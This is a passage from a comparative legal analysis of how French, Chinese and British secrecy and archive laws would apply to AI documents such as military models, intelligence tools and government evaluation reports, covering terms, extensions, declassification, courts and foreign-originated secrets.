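One objection, made in an amendment submitted to the Assemblée nationale, was that the bill set no maximum length for the extra secrecy. *Séance du 21 septembre 2021* (2021), the minutes of the Conseil supérieur des archives, an official advisory council, records Guyon's complaint that archivists had been able to apply a 50-year period on their own, but the body that produced a document could now decide when it opened. Other members of the council disliked that the change was made through a terrorism law, which the armed forces minister had defended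 in parliament without the culture minister present. The archivists' union representative Wladimir Susanj called the changes a democratic step backwards.

Jean-Charles Bédague, the official who presented on archive law, answered for the government at the same meeting. He said that the new clauses covered very few documents, all of them technical and not political. Archivists had themselves worried about having to open the plans of a nuclear power station that was still running. On intelligence, he argued that most files record what a service learned, not how. A report of a conversation with a source, for example, does not normally describe the techniques used to meet the source. The surveillance and interrogation methods of the Algerian War had lost their operational value long ago, but ways of making bombs from shop-bought products had not.

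His reply deals well with the fear that whole intelligence archives would close, but less well with Guyon's point. Anyone can check whether the navy still uses a ship, and clause a even requires a published act, but only the intelligence service can really know whether one of its methods still has operational value. It has little reason to announce when a method has lost that value. The government could answer Guyon's complaint only with safeguards, including a review by a committee of archive administrations and the right to ask a court for access.

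#### The Conseil constitutionnel's ruling

The Conseil constitutionnel upheld article 25 on 30 July 2021, the day the President signed the law, but it limited how officials may interpret it. According to Bédague's account to the advisory council, a site that is in fact no longer used counts as out of use even if no official act announcing this has been published. A ministry therefore cannot keep the plans of an abandoned base closed by never publishing one.

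The other limit is that the extension cannot apply to a document whose release would reveal nothing previously unknown, as the Conseil constitutionnel held. This matters because the exceptions for installations, weapons and deterrence cover documents that "relate to" them, which is broader than "reveal", the wording for intelligence. Almost any paper about a tank relates to its design. Other laboratories often rediscover and publish AI methods, so for those methods this limit may be the most useful protection in the scheme.

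### Whether AI work fits the exceptions

The statute does not mention AI, so how the exceptions apply to it is a matter of interpretation. The extension matters less for most AI work because it begins only when the ordinary period ends, which for a document from 2026 is 2076. By then, hardly any of today's models will still be running, and today's training methods will probably be common knowledge. The extension is more likely to affect AI documents tied to equipment or techniques that stay in use for decades.

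#### Weapons design

Clause b covers only equipment on the minister's list. The Ministère des armées' *Arrêté du 10 novembre 2021 désignant les matériels de guerre* (2021) includes combat aircraft, submarines, missiles, encryption and electronic warfare equipment, and radar, optical and acoustic detection systems. If the navy built a model that recognises submarines into a sonar, the model would almost certainly count as part of an acoustic detection system. Papers on its architecture and performance could stay closed for as long as the navy used the sonar.

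The list also has an entry for systems designed for conducting cyber-operations, which refers to the software category of the military export list. A model the ministry had trained to break into enemy networks fits that description. A commercial model that is good at hacking because it is good at programming fits less easily, since nobody designed it for hacking. If the ministry adapted the commercial model, the adapted weights and the adaptation method would probably qualify, but the original would not.

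More AI work may come under the clause without any change to the list. The defence procurement agency is rewriting its contracts to require open systems that can incorporate AI from start-ups and from the ministry's own AI agency, according to La Lettre's *Les armées durcissent les règles d'accès à leurs marchés* (2026). Once a start-up's model is part of a combat aircraft, the ministry's papers on the model arguably concern the aircraft's technical design.

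These models will also be easy to replace, which raises a problem the drafters probably did not foresee. Suppose the navy replaces the recognition model after three years but keeps the sonar for 40. The rule could mean that the old model's papers open after 50 years, even if the sonar is still in use, because the forces no longer use the model. It could also mean that the papers stay closed until the forces stop using the sonar. The wording slightly favours the second reading, since clause a mentions "parts" of installations and clause b does not mention parts of equipment. But an official would still have to show that the old papers revealed something unknown and harmful, which would be hard after 50 years of better models unless the papers also disclosed what the submarines sounded like.

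The general training trick that the company's engineers discovered should be the easiest to release. If anyone had published it by 2076, the Conseil constitutionnel's limit would rule out extending its secrecy. The paper's other contents might still justify withholding the paper, so officials would have to separate the trick from the sonar data.

#### Intelligence capabilities

Clauses c and d fit AI better than the weapons clause does. They apply to documents that reveal what a service can do or how it does it, and they require neither a list nor physical equipment. If the DGSE trained a model to sort intercepted calls, the weights, the training method and the error rates would all reveal a technical capability. A budget note showing that the service could process a particular language might reveal one too.

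Bédague's argument that intelligence reports seldom reveal methods may also be weaker for AI. A human analyst's report can leave out how the analyst worked, but software may store an automated report in the same file as the model's name, the prompt, a confidence score and a list of the data searched. Officials could remove these details before release, but in a large digital archive they might find it easier to withhold the whole file.

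The end condition could also be read broadly. A service might say that a method from 2027 still had value in 2077 because its current systems were built on it. Bédague told the advisory council that the clause was not meant to protect techniques that are already known, so a method in every textbook would not be covered. It is less clear whether a service could keep its use of the method secret, since that would be previously unknown even if the method was not.

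#### Installations and nuclear deterrence

Clause a would probably cover the plans, power supply and physical protection of Asgard, the defence ministry's AI supercomputer outside Paris. It would not cover the models that run there, because a model isn't a characteristic of the building. Because the clause also mentions sites "with similar characteristics", the plans could stay closed after Asgard had shut if the ministry had built other centres on the same pattern.

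The clause on deterrence would apply to AI that helped protect missile submarines or their communications. These programmes last longer than most, so their papers are among the AI papers from 2026 most likely to remain closed after 2076.

#### The permanent ban

Part II of article L213-2 forbids access to archives whose release could spread information that makes it possible to design, manufacture, use or locate nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or other weapons with comparable direct or indirect destructive effects. The 2021 law added radiological weapons. No date or event ends the ban. The Conseil constitutionnel's limit on the extensions applies to the clauses added in 2021, so it does not clearly help a reader who argues that the information is already known.

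If a model gave testers working instructions for a biological weapon and they copied the answers into an appendix of their evaluation report, the ban would keep that appendix closed forever. The ban would give officials no reason to withhold the pages on the testers' schedule or the developer's sales plans, which contain no such information. In practice, access to those pages would depend largely on whether officials separated them from the appendix or closed the whole report.

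Whether the ban covers prompts is less certain. A prompt that got past a model's safeguards contains no weapons information, but the ban covers archives whose release is *likely to lead to* the spread of such information. An official could reasonably apply it to the prompt while people could still use the model. Once the model no longer existed, releasing the prompt would not spread weapons information, but there is no review date on which anyone would have to check whether the ban still applied.

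The same wording could cover model weights. A model trained on the state's nuclear weapons data would probably fall under the ban if users could extract that data. The case is weaker for a general model that could help a skilled person with a pathogen. Read literally, the ban would apply, because releasing the weights releases that help. But that reading would permanently close the state's copy of an open-weight model that anyone could download, and a court might prefer to reserve the ban for material about weapons.

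Whether AI could count as one of the "other weapons" depends mostly on its purpose. The words "direct or indirect" might cover a cyberweapon meant to shut down power and hospitals across a country, if the resulting deaths were on the scale of a chemical attack. A general-purpose model is not a weapon, even if some of its uses are dangerous. Officials would seldom need to argue that AI is a weapon, because the 50-year rule and the cyber-operations entry already give them other grounds for secrecy.

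Some evidence suggests that the ban can reach beyond technical recipes. In September 2021, the historian Christophe Lafaye asked the defence archives for papers on the French army's use of chemical agents against fighters in caves during the Algerian War. According to *Lever les tabous sur l'utilisation de l'arme chimique pendant la guerre d'Algérie* (Lafaye and Mansat, 2022), the archives cited both the permanent ban and article 25. The events were about 60 years old, and the researchers wanted to identify victims and missing people. The article gives only their side, and the boxes may well have contained formulas. Still, the case suggests that a historian in 2090 might meet the same ban when asking what French officials knew in 2026 about AI and biological weapons.

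### Ways to get in early

Article L213-3 lets a reader ask for individual permission to see a document before its waiting period ends, including under the extensions of 2021. The archives administration grants permission if the authority that produced the document agrees and the reader's interest in the document outweighs the harm to the interests that the secrecy protects. The article applies only to the periods in part I of article L213-2, so readers cannot use it to get around the permanent ban.

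Since July 2021 the heads of departmental archives can grant permission themselves, but only the culture minister can refuse it, and must give reasons. The armed forces ministry runs its own archives, which would hold most papers on military AI, and answers requests for them itself. For classified documents less than 50 years old, archivists still have to ask the issuing authority to declassify them. Bruno Ricard, the director of the national archives, told the advisory council that these procedures needed to become quick enough for researchers.

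Permission lets only the applicant read the file and does not release it to the public. Applicants normally promise not to publish anything that would harm the protected interests. This arrangement suits a historian who wants to know why a ministry rejected a model, but it is much less useful to an engineer who wants to publish a better training method.

#### CADA and the courts

A reader whose request is refused or goes unanswered for a month can take the case to the Commission d'accès aux documents administratifs (CADA), an independent commission that gives opinions on access to official documents. Its opinions do not bind the ministry, but the reader must seek one before suing, and a favourable opinion helps in court. CADA's *Rapport d'activité 2025* devotes a chapter to refusals on grounds of public or personal safety. A ministry might well cite those grounds to withhold an AI evaluation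 that nobody had classified.

The administrative courts then review the refusal in full, not just whether it was reasonable, and they can read the document themselves. In June 2020 the Conseil d'État used this power to give François Graner, a physicist who researches France's role in Rwanda, access to President Mitterrand's papers on the subject. It held that judges should weigh the interests as they stand on the day of the ruling. That would help people seeking AI records, because a method that was sensitive when the ministry refused might be obsolete by the time the court decided.

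A court case can take years, though. Graner asked the defence archives for 104 files on Rwanda in February 2021, and the ministry eventually let him see seven. The case reached a hearing in Paris in July 2025, together with similar requests, and the rapporteure publique recommended that the court reject them, according to the campaign group Survie's *Génocide des Tutsis* (2025). Malagardis (2025), writing in *Libération* that month, described French refusals as renewable indefinitely. A reader can apply again, but each new application goes to the same ministry.

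#### The commission on defence secrecy

If the document is still classified, the court can order a referral to the Commission du secret de la défense nationale (CSDN). Its five members are three senior judges and two members of parliament, and they can see the classified material. They advise the minister responsible on whether to declassify all of it, part of it or none. The minister decides and may ignore the advice, but must do so publicly because the commission's conclusion appears in the *Journal officiel*.

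Only a French court that needs a document for a case, or the heads of certain parliamentary committees, can apply to the CSDN. An AI evaluation could reach it if, for example, the victims of an accident sued the developer and the judge wanted to know what government testers had told ministers. A researcher who simply wanted to read the evaluation would first have to go to court over the refusal of access.

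Many lawsuits led the government to declassify 233 documents on its nuclear tests in Polynesia, in four batches during 2013, according to testimony to a parliamentary inquiry published by the Assemblée nationale. They included reports on radioactive fallout and the cleaning of the atolls. The permanent ban on releasing nuclear weapons information did not prevent this, because records of where fallout landed do not help anyone build a bomb.

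#### Opening a whole collection

The archives administration can also open a whole collection to everyone early if the authority that produced it agrees. An order of 24 December 2015 opened 1.2 kilometres of files on the Second World War, according to *Travailler sur la Seconde Guerre mondiale* (2026), a conference notice from the historians' association H2C. Later orders opened papers on people who disappeared during the Algerian War.

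Opening a collection lets readers publish what they find, which avoids the main weakness of individual permission. It also depends most on politics. The collections opened in this way concerned deaths and injustices that families, historians and campaigners had spent decades trying to document. A serious accident involving a model that French officials had tested might produce similar pressure to open the evaluation reports. A campaign to release an obsolete training method seems unlikely.

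## China: fixed terms, yearly review and extension

A French document classified today may stay secret for 50 years. In China the normal limits are much shorter, and officials must review each of their secrets every year. Under the written rules, secrecy over AI work would therefore end soonest in China, but much depends on how often officials extend a term, and outsiders can see very little of that.

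### Setting the term

The legislature revised the State Secrets Law on 27 February 2024, and the new version took effect on 1 May that year. Article 20 requires officials to limit secrecy to the period necessary for national security and interests, and sets a maximum period for each level of secrecy.

| Level | Longest normal term | Latest normal expiry for a document issued in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
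| Top secret | 30 years | March 2056 |
| Secret | 20 years | March 2046 |
| Confidential | 10 years | March 2036 |

The organisation that classifies something must choose a term within the ceiling. The term runs from the date of issue on the document, under the law's implementing regulations, which the State Council, China's cabinet, revised in July 2024. If a secret carries no such date, the term starts when the organisation notifies the people entitled to know. This could matter for a training method, which may exist in code for months before anyone formally documents it.

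Officials who cannot settle on a period may fix an end date or set a condition for declassification. Under article 32 of the 2025 provisions on classification, the condition must be clear, specific and reasonable. A condition might suit AI better than a date, since it is hard to predict how quickly others will catch up. The rules allow an official to write, for example, that a method stops being secret once a comparable one appears in a published paper, but it is unknown whether anyone has set such a condition for AI work.

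The ceilings apply unless the state has "provided otherwise". The official scope lists for each field can make a matter secret for the "long term", with no end date. Officials may use this mark only if a list expressly calls for it. Ending long-term secrecy requires approval from the central body that wrote the list, which has 30 days to decide.

Outsiders cannot see the lists, so they cannot check whether any includes a long-term entry for AI. A general training method seems unlikely to have one because its value fades within years, while a model for breaking foreign codes seems more likely to.

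If a Chinese official forgets to state a term, the document gets the full 30, 20 or 10 years for its level. A British SECRET marking with no date, by contrast, lasts until somebody removes it.

### The yearly review

The 2010 version of the law required organisations to review their secrets "regularly", as NPC Observer's comparison shows. Since 2024 they have had to do so every year. The legislature also made officials liable to discipline if they neglect the review and serious consequences follow. According to 蒙城县人民政府's *新修订《中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法》自2024年5月1日起施行* (2024), an official explanation on a county website, the revision adopted methods that had already worked in practice.

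Article 42 of the 2025 provisions gives four grounds on which the organisation must declassify before the term is over:

- a change in the law or in a scope list means that the matter is no longer a state secret
- publication would not harm national security and interests, and the matter no longer needs secrecy
- current rules require disclosure, or the public needs to know
- the document draws on another secret that has already lost its status

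The third ground could support declassifying an evaluation report. If testers found that a model already on sale gave usable help with a poison, an official could argue that the public needed a warning. But the official could also decide that no warning was needed, and the rule gives the public no way to compel disclosure.

The fourth ground deals with derivative classification. It avoids a problem that French engineers may face, where information released in one document stays secret in another. Suppose a Chinese organisation classifies a method as confidential for ten years in 2026, and a contractor writes a technical plan in 2030 that describes the method in detail. When the method loses its secrecy in 2036, the contractor must declassify the plan too, even if the plan's own term runs longer. If unsure, the contractor can ask the organisation that classified the method, which has to reply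 promptly, though the provisions set no deadline. Any improvement the contractor added could still be secret in its own right.

Officials may also mark the passages that make a document secret, called secret points. Legislators debating the 2024 revision had worried about excessive classification. Under the 2025 provisions, the whole document takes the highest level and the longest term of any passage in it, so an evaluation report containing one paragraph with a 20-year term would keep its marking for 20 years. Staff can still see which pages are harmless and could probably reuse them in a new, open document. Geotechnopolit's *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* is therefore only partly right to argue that marking such passages keeps one secret sentence from making a whole document secret.

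A yearly review suits the pace of AI research much better than Britain's first review after about five years. But the Chinese reviewers work for the organisation that classified the material, and they do not have to explain to outsiders why they kept it secret. An organisation with thousands of secrets probably cannot review each one carefully every year.

### Expiry and extension

Secrecy ends automatically when the term runs out. The 2010 law already had this rule, and the legislature kept it. An October 2023 draft added that a secret lapses only if nobody has decided to extend it, but legislators left those words out of the final text.

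Article 43 of the 2025 provisions brings back a similar rule. A secret with a stated period lapses once the period has ended and the classifying organisation has reviewed it without extending it. Read strictly, this rule might mean that a forgotten secret never lapses, because nobody has reviewed it. But the law does not make lapsing depend on a review, and an agency's provisions cannot override a law, so the secret should lapse when its period ends. An engineer who wanted to publish an old method would still be wise to ask first.

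To extend a term, the classifying organisation or its superior must make the decision, and written notice must reach everyone entitled to know the secret, before the term ends. Since 2024 the organisation has also had to reconsider the classification level and who may know the secret. Members of the legislature's Standing Committee proposed this requirement shortly before the final vote, according to committee reports translated by Geotechnopolit.

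Suppose a state laboratory classifies a training method as confidential in March 2026 for five years, and the scope list allows ten. In 2031 the laboratory can extend the term to 2036 on its own authority. Any extension past 2036 needs approval from the central body that wrote the list, which again has 30 days to answer. The provisions limit neither the number of extensions nor their total length. They also include no rule for what happens if the central body has not answered when the term runs out.

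British departments can also ask repeatedly to retain a record, but an independent council sees most of their applications. In China, the request goes to the officials who decided that such matters should be secret.

### When a rival publishes the same method

Article 21 of the 2015 Provisions on scientific secrecy could also shorten secrecy over science and technology a good deal. It requires officials to declassify a matter early if it has spread and nothing can be done about it, if a change in the law or the lists means it is no longer a secret, or if publication would do no harm.

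If a Chinese state laboratory held a classified method that halves the computing power needed for training, and a company in California published the same method in 2028, the laboratory's engineers would have a strong case for declassification. Anyone could read the paper, and no Chinese official could withdraw it. If the laboratory had discovered the method after the paper came out, officials could not have classified it, because it would already have been public.

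An official who wanted to keep the secret could make two arguments. The weaker one is that the matter has not "spread", because the company found the method independently and nothing leaked from China, but article 21 does not depend on how the matter became known. The better argument is that the two methods differ, which in AI would often be true. The Californian paper may describe the general idea, while the Chinese file contains the exact settings, the data recipe and a list of failed attempts that would save a rival months of work. The official should then declassify the general idea and keep only the details secret, but the Provisions do not expressly require officials to split a secret in this way.

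Publication abroad does not end the secrecy by itself. The laboratory's engineers remain bound until the laboratory or its superior decides to end it. Someone should consider the question at the yearly review, within about 12 months, but by then other laboratories may have moved on to the next method. A declassification condition that mentioned publication elsewhere would be quicker, because the secrecy would end as soon as the condition was met.

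The engineers would lose credit for the discovery because a competitor published first. Under Article 38 of the 2015 Provisions, institutions may not penalize researchers in promotions or prizes for being unable to publish their results, and must judge unpublished papers fairly on their quality. This could help an engineer who stays in the state system, but a foreign employer could not read the work.

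The rule is simpler to apply to stolen weights. Once thousands of people have downloaded a classified model, it clearly can no longer be contained, and officials should declassify it, however embarrassing the theft. The training recipe and data could stay secret.

Military AI falls under separate departmental rules and may not benefit from these provisions. The State Secrets Law still imposes the general duty to declassify what would do no harm, but it does not contain the specific duty about matters that have spread.

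### From declassified to public

Chinese officials distinguish declassification from release as firmly as British officials do. One question in a staff quiz at the Institute of Modern Physics, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is whether a secret "changes", becomes "public" or becomes "declassified" when its secrecy term runs out. The correct answer is "declassified".

An organisation that wants to publish a declassified document must first carry out a separate secrecy review, which the implementing regulations require it to do item by item. If another organisation produced the secret, that organisation must agree to publication. A university that had received a ministry's evaluation report would therefore have to review it and get the ministry's agreement before posting it online, even after the secrecy term had ended.

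Before publication, officials must also remove the old secrecy marking and cover other sensitive content. Readers may therefore not learn that a document was ever secret, which would make it harder to find out how much AI work the state had classified. British archives leave the old stamp in place.

Some material has no secrecy level but still does not circulate freely. *科技报告保密等级代码与标识*, a Chinese standard for marking technical reports on research projects, includes a "restricted" grade for reports that contain technical know-how or sensitive information. This grade limits who may use a report for a certain period. A report on a new data-cleaning technique from a state-funded university project would fit it well. Researchers are much better off if their report is restricted than if it is a state secret, because the criminal rules on state secrets do not apply, but the public cannot read the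 report in either case.

### Work secrets

Article 64 of the State Secrets Law, added in 2024, covers "work secrets", meaning information that an organisation produces or obtains in its official work, that is not a state secret, and whose leak would have "certain adverse effects". The law sets no secrecy levels, maximum term or yearly review for work secrets, and leaves the details to separate rules. Under the implementing regulations, each central ministry draws up a list of the work secrets in its field and files it with the state secrecy administration.

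The October 2023 draft was narrower, requiring the leak to obstruct the organisation's work or to harm national security or the public interest. The final wording requires only some adverse effect, which might include an embarrassing news story.

Geotechnopolit disagrees with critics who see this as an expansion of state power. It points out that the term "work secrets" has appeared in the Civil Servant Law since 2005, that the duty falls mainly on government staff, and that the United States has a similar category of controlled but unclassified information. It adds that Chinese legislators tend to write broadly and leave details to later rules. These points make it unlikely that a private AI company would have to protect work secrets of its own. But Geotechnopolit concedes that the category is vague and that businesses may find it harder to get information from officials.

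Work secrets could weaken the time limits for AI work. Suppose the evaluation report's secrecy ends in 2036. By then the prompts that got past the model's safeguards no longer work on anything, but one page also shows that testers had only a week. The ministry could treat that page as a work secret and withhold it with no end date. In Britain, the exemption that officials would most likely use for such a page lapses after 20 years. China's rules on government information also let agencies withhold internal and deliberative material, so the ministry might not need to call the page a work secret.

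### The archives and the 25-year rule

Article 27 of China's Archives Law, in the version in force since January 2021, requires state archives at county level and above to open files to the public 25 years after their creation, down from 30 years. Files on the economy, education, science, technology and culture may open sooner. Files that involve national security or major national interests, or that are otherwise unsuitable for opening, may open later, and the law sets no maximum for the delay.

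The Archives Law leaves declassification to the secrecy rules, so a file must satisfy both before it can open. If officials classified an evaluation report as secret in March 2026 for the full 20 years, its classification would end in March 2046 and it should open in 2051. A top secret report could stay classified, and therefore closed, until 2056. An archivist might also have to decide whether a report on a dangerous model is a scientific file, which may open early, or a security file, which may open late. Nothing in the article settles this, and a cautious archivist would probably choose security.

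The organisation that produced a file has a say in its first marking, can ask the archive to restrict parts of it at handover, and reviews it with the archive before it opens. If an archive fails to open files as the rules require, a person can complain to the archive authorities, who must investigate and report back. A complaint would be of little use if the archive relied on the security exception.

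Access does not include a right to publish. Only the archive or the responsible agency may publish state-owned files or allow others to publish them. A historian could read a ministry's 2026 assessment of an AI model but would need permission to publish it.

The law also applies to private companies, which British archive law largely does not cover. Non-state companies must preserve records of their main research and production activities. If such records have important value to the state or ought to be confidential, the owner may not sell or give them to foreigners and needs approval to send them abroad, even over the internet. The 25-year opening rule does not apply while the company keeps the records itself, and the company may publish them when it likes.

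An AI laboratory's research logs could fall under these provisions if officials considered them important enough. Model weights are a less certain case, because the law defines archives as historical records in text, charts, sound, images and other forms, and a working model would be an unusual historical record. For a company with a foreign buyer, the restriction might matter as much as classification.

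### Who checks the officials

Almost everyone who supervises Chinese classification decisions works inside the administration. Organisations report their yearly numbers of new, changed and ended secrets to the secrecy department at their level of government. That department inspects the organisations and can tell them to correct mistakes. A superior body can declassify a subordinate's secret directly. Organisations must also notify the science authorities within 20 working days of classifying or declassifying scientific information.

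Disputes over classification are also handled internally. Under the implementing regulations, an organisation that thinks another's classification is wrong can object to it, then take the matter to the provincial or national secrecy administration. During the dispute, everyone must protect the material at the highest level that either side claims. Only organisations can use this procedure, so an engineer would have to persuade an employer to object. A private laboratory with a classified method could perhaps use it, if officials accepted that it was a unit involved with state secrets.

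In criminal cases, investigators and courts ask the national or provincial secrecy administration whether leaked information was a state secret when this is in question, and it normally answers within 30 days. Someone on trial for revealing a training method would therefore depend on an assessment by the body that oversees classification, and would have little chance to argue that the method had already lost its value.

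Under Article 51 of the 2025 provisions, officials can face the same penalties for releasing what should stay secret as for withholding what should be open. In practice, release is probably much riskier for the official, so one who is unsure has good reason to extend the secrecy term. A wrongly released method might turn up in a foreign laboratory, and an investigator could trace it to the person who signed the release. The loss from keeping a method secret five years too long is hard to see, so it is less likely to lead to serious discipline, which requires serious consequences. Organisations must also include secrecy duties in annual staff appraisals, and Henan's provincial secrecy rules, in force since February 2026, repeat this requirement.

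#### Can a court review a classification?

A member of the public can ask an agency for information and sue if it refuses, but the court's review is narrow when the agency answers that the information is a state secret. *政府信息公开中对涉及国家秘密信息的审查与认定* is a summary of the case law that a Beijing social media account on administrative judgments produced and the city government of Ningguo reposted in 2020. According to the summary, judges look at the agency's paperwork to check whether the agency examined the information for secrecy, whether the information falls within a category of state secret, and whether officials followed the classification procedure. They do not decide in such a case whether the classification itself was lawful.

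A journalist who sued for the evaluation report might therefore win if the ministry could not produce a record of the classification. If the ministry produced a proper record, with the official's name and the entry in the scope list, the journalist would almost certainly lose, even if the report were harmless. French judges, by contrast, can read a closed archive document themselves and decide whether the refusal was right.

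The summary is not binding, and the court rules have changed since. A new Supreme People's Court interpretation on government information disclosure cases took effect on 1 June 2025 (Supreme People's Court, *SPC issues judicial interpretation concerning adjudication of government information disclosure cases*, 2025). Judges may have adjusted their approach, but a move to judging the substance of state secrets would be a large change and seems unlikely.

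The Chinese legal scholars Bi Ying and Li Yinghui (2015), in *论解密权的行使与控制*, describe declassification as an administrative power that leaves officials considerable discretion. They argue that the rule of law requires controls on how officials use it, and that timely declassification serves both security and the citizen's right to know. The reforms of 2024 and 2025 partly met the need for controls with yearly reviews, written records and discipline for neglect, all of which officials apply to one another.

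### What happens in practice

China's secrecy departments collect figures on how many secrets the country declassifies each year, but no national total appears to be public. Without one, outsiders cannot calculate how often secrecy terms end on time and how often officials extend them. The available evidence concerns particular archives and cases.

Old secrets seem to end slowly in the archives, which declassify their holdings under interim rules from 1991. Zhang Siying (2024), an archivist in Guangzhou, found in the journal *北京档案* that these rules define terms unclearly, leave it uncertain who is responsible, and lack proper procedures and standards. The 2025 provisions call for new rules for secret files already in the archives, and the implementing regulations require the organisation that classified the files to review them. That organisation may have little interest in files it gave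 up decades ago. If it no longer exists, its successor or a body that officials designate must review them.

Li Minghua, then head of the National Archives Administration, similarly told the legislature in 2019 that unclear responsibility for reviewing files had long held back their opening. Some provinces had tried to deal with this earlier. Guangdong's archive authority was already reviewing the classified files in its care by 2015, which suggests that many had kept their markings longer than necessary.

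The Central Archives in Beijing hold the records of the Communist Party and of the central government since 1949. Osawa Takehiko, a specialist at Japan's National Archives, writes in a study of the revised Archives Law that they were closed to the general public until the end of the 2010s. Osawa dates the first openings, which included papers of Mao Zedong, to December 2021. A sixth batch followed in August 2024, around the 120th anniversary of Deng Xiaoping's birth. Osawa sees a trend towards openness in the law's text but finds that much about how it is applied remains unclear. Papers that the party selects for a leader's anniversary are weak evidence of how it would treat a technical report, and some archives elsewhere have closed files that readers could once order.

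Two cases outside the archives show officials ending secrecy when they wanted to. In 2005 the state secrecy administration and the civil affairs ministry decided that death tolls from natural disasters were no longer state secrets. The change applied to the whole category and made old figures available as well as new ones. In early 2013 the environment ministry refused a lawyer's request for the results of a national soil pollution survey, saying they were a state secret. After widespread criticism in the Chinese press, the government published a summary in April 2014 showing that about 16 per cent of the samples exceeded pollution limits.

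The soil survey is the closer parallel to an AI evaluation, since it was a technical study with embarrassing results that mattered to public safety. It was released about 14 months after the refusal, much sooner than any ordinary secrecy term would have required, though the government chose what to put in the summary. People could ask for the survey because they knew it existed, whereas the public would not know to ask for a classified test of an unreleased model unless somebody had first revealed that the test took place.

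## Secrets received from another state

A government can usually choose to publish its own secrets, but if a secret came from another government, it has to ask that government first. Diplomats and archivists call this originator consent, and British judges call it the control principle. The rule matters for AI in Britain and France because American companies built most of the strongest models, and American agencies may know things about those models that European testers do not.

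### How a foreign secret spreads through the files

1. One state passes a finding to another in confidence. The terms usually come from a security agreement between the two, and the marking on the document repeats them.
2. Officials in the receiving state protect the document at their own equivalent level. They keep the mark of the country it came from, so that a later reader knows whom to ask.
3. Analysts use the finding in their own reports. Through derivative classification, each new report takes on the restriction along with the borrowed sentence.
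4. Years later the receiving state wants to release one of those reports. It must find every foreign sentence and ask for permission, and the other state need not agree, explain itself or reply by any particular date.

The third step causes most of the problems. If an analyst paraphrases a foreign finding without noting its source, the next reviewer cannot tell which sentences contain foreign information, and a cautious reviewer will withhold too much.

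Governments accept this rule because each has secrets in other countries' files. British freedom-of-information guidance, reproduced by the Commonwealth Human Rights Initiative, warns that if Britain breaks a state's confidence, that state and others may share less in future. This is a fair point, since Britain could not publish a finding it never received. But the rule also lets officials withhold evidence of their own conduct on the ground that it came from abroad.

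### The Binyam Mohamed case

Pakistani officers arrested Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian who had lived in Britain, at Karachi airport in 2002. He spent more than six years in detention, ending at Guantánamo Bay, and said his interrogators had tortured him. In 2008, facing an American military prosecution, he asked the High Court in London to order the British government to hand over documents that would support his account. The court found that British officials had become involved in the wrongdoing by helping with his interrogation, and that he was entitled to the documents unless national security prevented it.

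The High Court left seven short paragraphs out of the published version of its judgment on Binyam Mohamed. They summarised what American officials had told British intelligence about his treatment, which included prolonged sleep deprivation and threats. The Foreign Secretary, David Miliband, certified that publishing them would create a real risk of serious harm to national security, because the United States had not agreed to their release. The High Court decided in October 2009 to publish them anyway. All three appeal judges upheld that decision on 10 February 2010, according to the Court of Appeal's official summary, *Mohamed, R (on the application) v Secretary of State* (2010).

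Sir Anthony May, one of the three appeal judges, saw the case as a contest between open justice and the confidentiality of shared intelligence, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Mutual confidentiality between intelligence services trumped by open justice requirements* (2010). The court took the control principle seriously but did not treat it as binding law. The paragraphs revealed no agents or methods, and they concerned official wrongdoing, which the public has a strong interest in knowing about. An American judge had also accepted Mohamed's account in a published ruling about another Guantánamo prisoner, so there was little left to protect.

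The government accepted the ruling "in the light of disclosures in the US court" and maintained that the judgment upheld the control principle, according to Common Dreams' *Binyam Mohamed torture evidence must be revealed, judges rule* (2010). Miliband told MPs that the government would have won without the American disclosure. On that reading, the case helps someone who wants to publish a foreign secret mainly when the other country has already disclosed it.

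### What the Justice and Security Act changed

Mohamed's lawyers had relied on a *Norwich Pharmacal* order, which requires a third party mixed up in someone else's wrongdoing to give information to the victim. The name comes from a 1974 case in which a drug company needed customs officials to identify the importers of a chemical it had patented. The explanatory notes to the 2013 Act, *Background on “Norwich Pharmacal” and similar jurisdictions* (2013), count at least nine attempts since 2008 to use such orders to obtain sensitive government information, which foreign partners had often supplied in confidence.

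Section 17 of the UK's *Justice and Security Act 2013* stops courts from using this power to order disclosure of "sensitive information", which includes anything held by, supplied by or relating to a British intelligence service, and anything derived even partly from what one supplied. A minister can bar disclosure of other information by certifying that it would damage national security or international relations. A claimant can ask a court to review the certificate, but only on the narrow grounds of judicial review. Material from the intelligence services needs no certificate, so the judge cannot weigh the case for disclosing it against the case for secrecy.

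If the Act had been in force in 2008, the High Court could not have ordered disclosure to Mohamed, and the dispute over the seven paragraphs would probably not have arisen. The Act does not prevent ministers from publishing, and it does not affect freedom-of-information requests.

The UK government justified the change by saying that the judgment had prompted a review of intelligence-sharing arrangements, caused some material to be withheld and made the Americans more cautious. This is plausible, but the government had lost the case, and outsiders cannot check what the Americans held back. While the Bill was before Parliament, the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Justice and Security Bill* described the Bill's definition of sensitive information as very wide.

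### Rules for secrets that cross a border

British criminal law treats foreign secrets more strictly than most domestic ones. Under section 3 of the *Official Secrets Act 1989*, the fact that another state supplied information in confidence may be enough to show that disclosing it was likely to do harm. The information counts as confidential for as long as the terms on which Britain received it require. An engineer's risk in discussing an American AI method can therefore depend on terms the engineer has never seen, as well as on how widely known the method has become.

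Section 6 covers secrets that Britain has shared with other states. If somebody leaked the submarine-recognition model's performance figures from the US Navy, a journalist in London who knowingly published them could commit an offence, provided that publication was damaging. American authorisation or earlier American publication would protect the journalist, even if Britain had expected the Americans to ask first.

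In France, IGI 1300 protects foreign classified information at the equivalent French level and leaves declassification to the state that sent it. Article 414-9 of the penal code extends the secrecy offences to information shared under a published security agreement and to secrets exchanged with EU institutions. The position after 50 years is less clear, because the heritage code makes no exception for foreign secrets. IGI 1300 cannot override the code, but a ratified treaty can, because treaties rank above statutes in France. Access might therefore depend on the wording of the particular security agreement.

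Under the EU Council's security rules, Decision 2013/488/EU, nobody may lower or remove the classification of EU classified information without the originator's prior written consent. Before officials pass a document to a country outside the Union, they must also obtain consent from the originators of any source material in it. If nobody can establish who the originator was, as often happens with old files, the Council takes over the role. The Council's secretariat must review the classification of its own documents at least every five years, but the review does not let it declassify a French or German paper. The European Commission, whose AI Office evaluates models, has similar rules.

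China's State Secrets Law requires officials to classify matters that China has undertaken to other parties to keep secret. The law does not explain how such an undertaking fits with the normal limits of 10, 20 and 30 years. An official could probably extend the term for as long as the undertaking lasted.

### What the AI Security Institute keeps confidential

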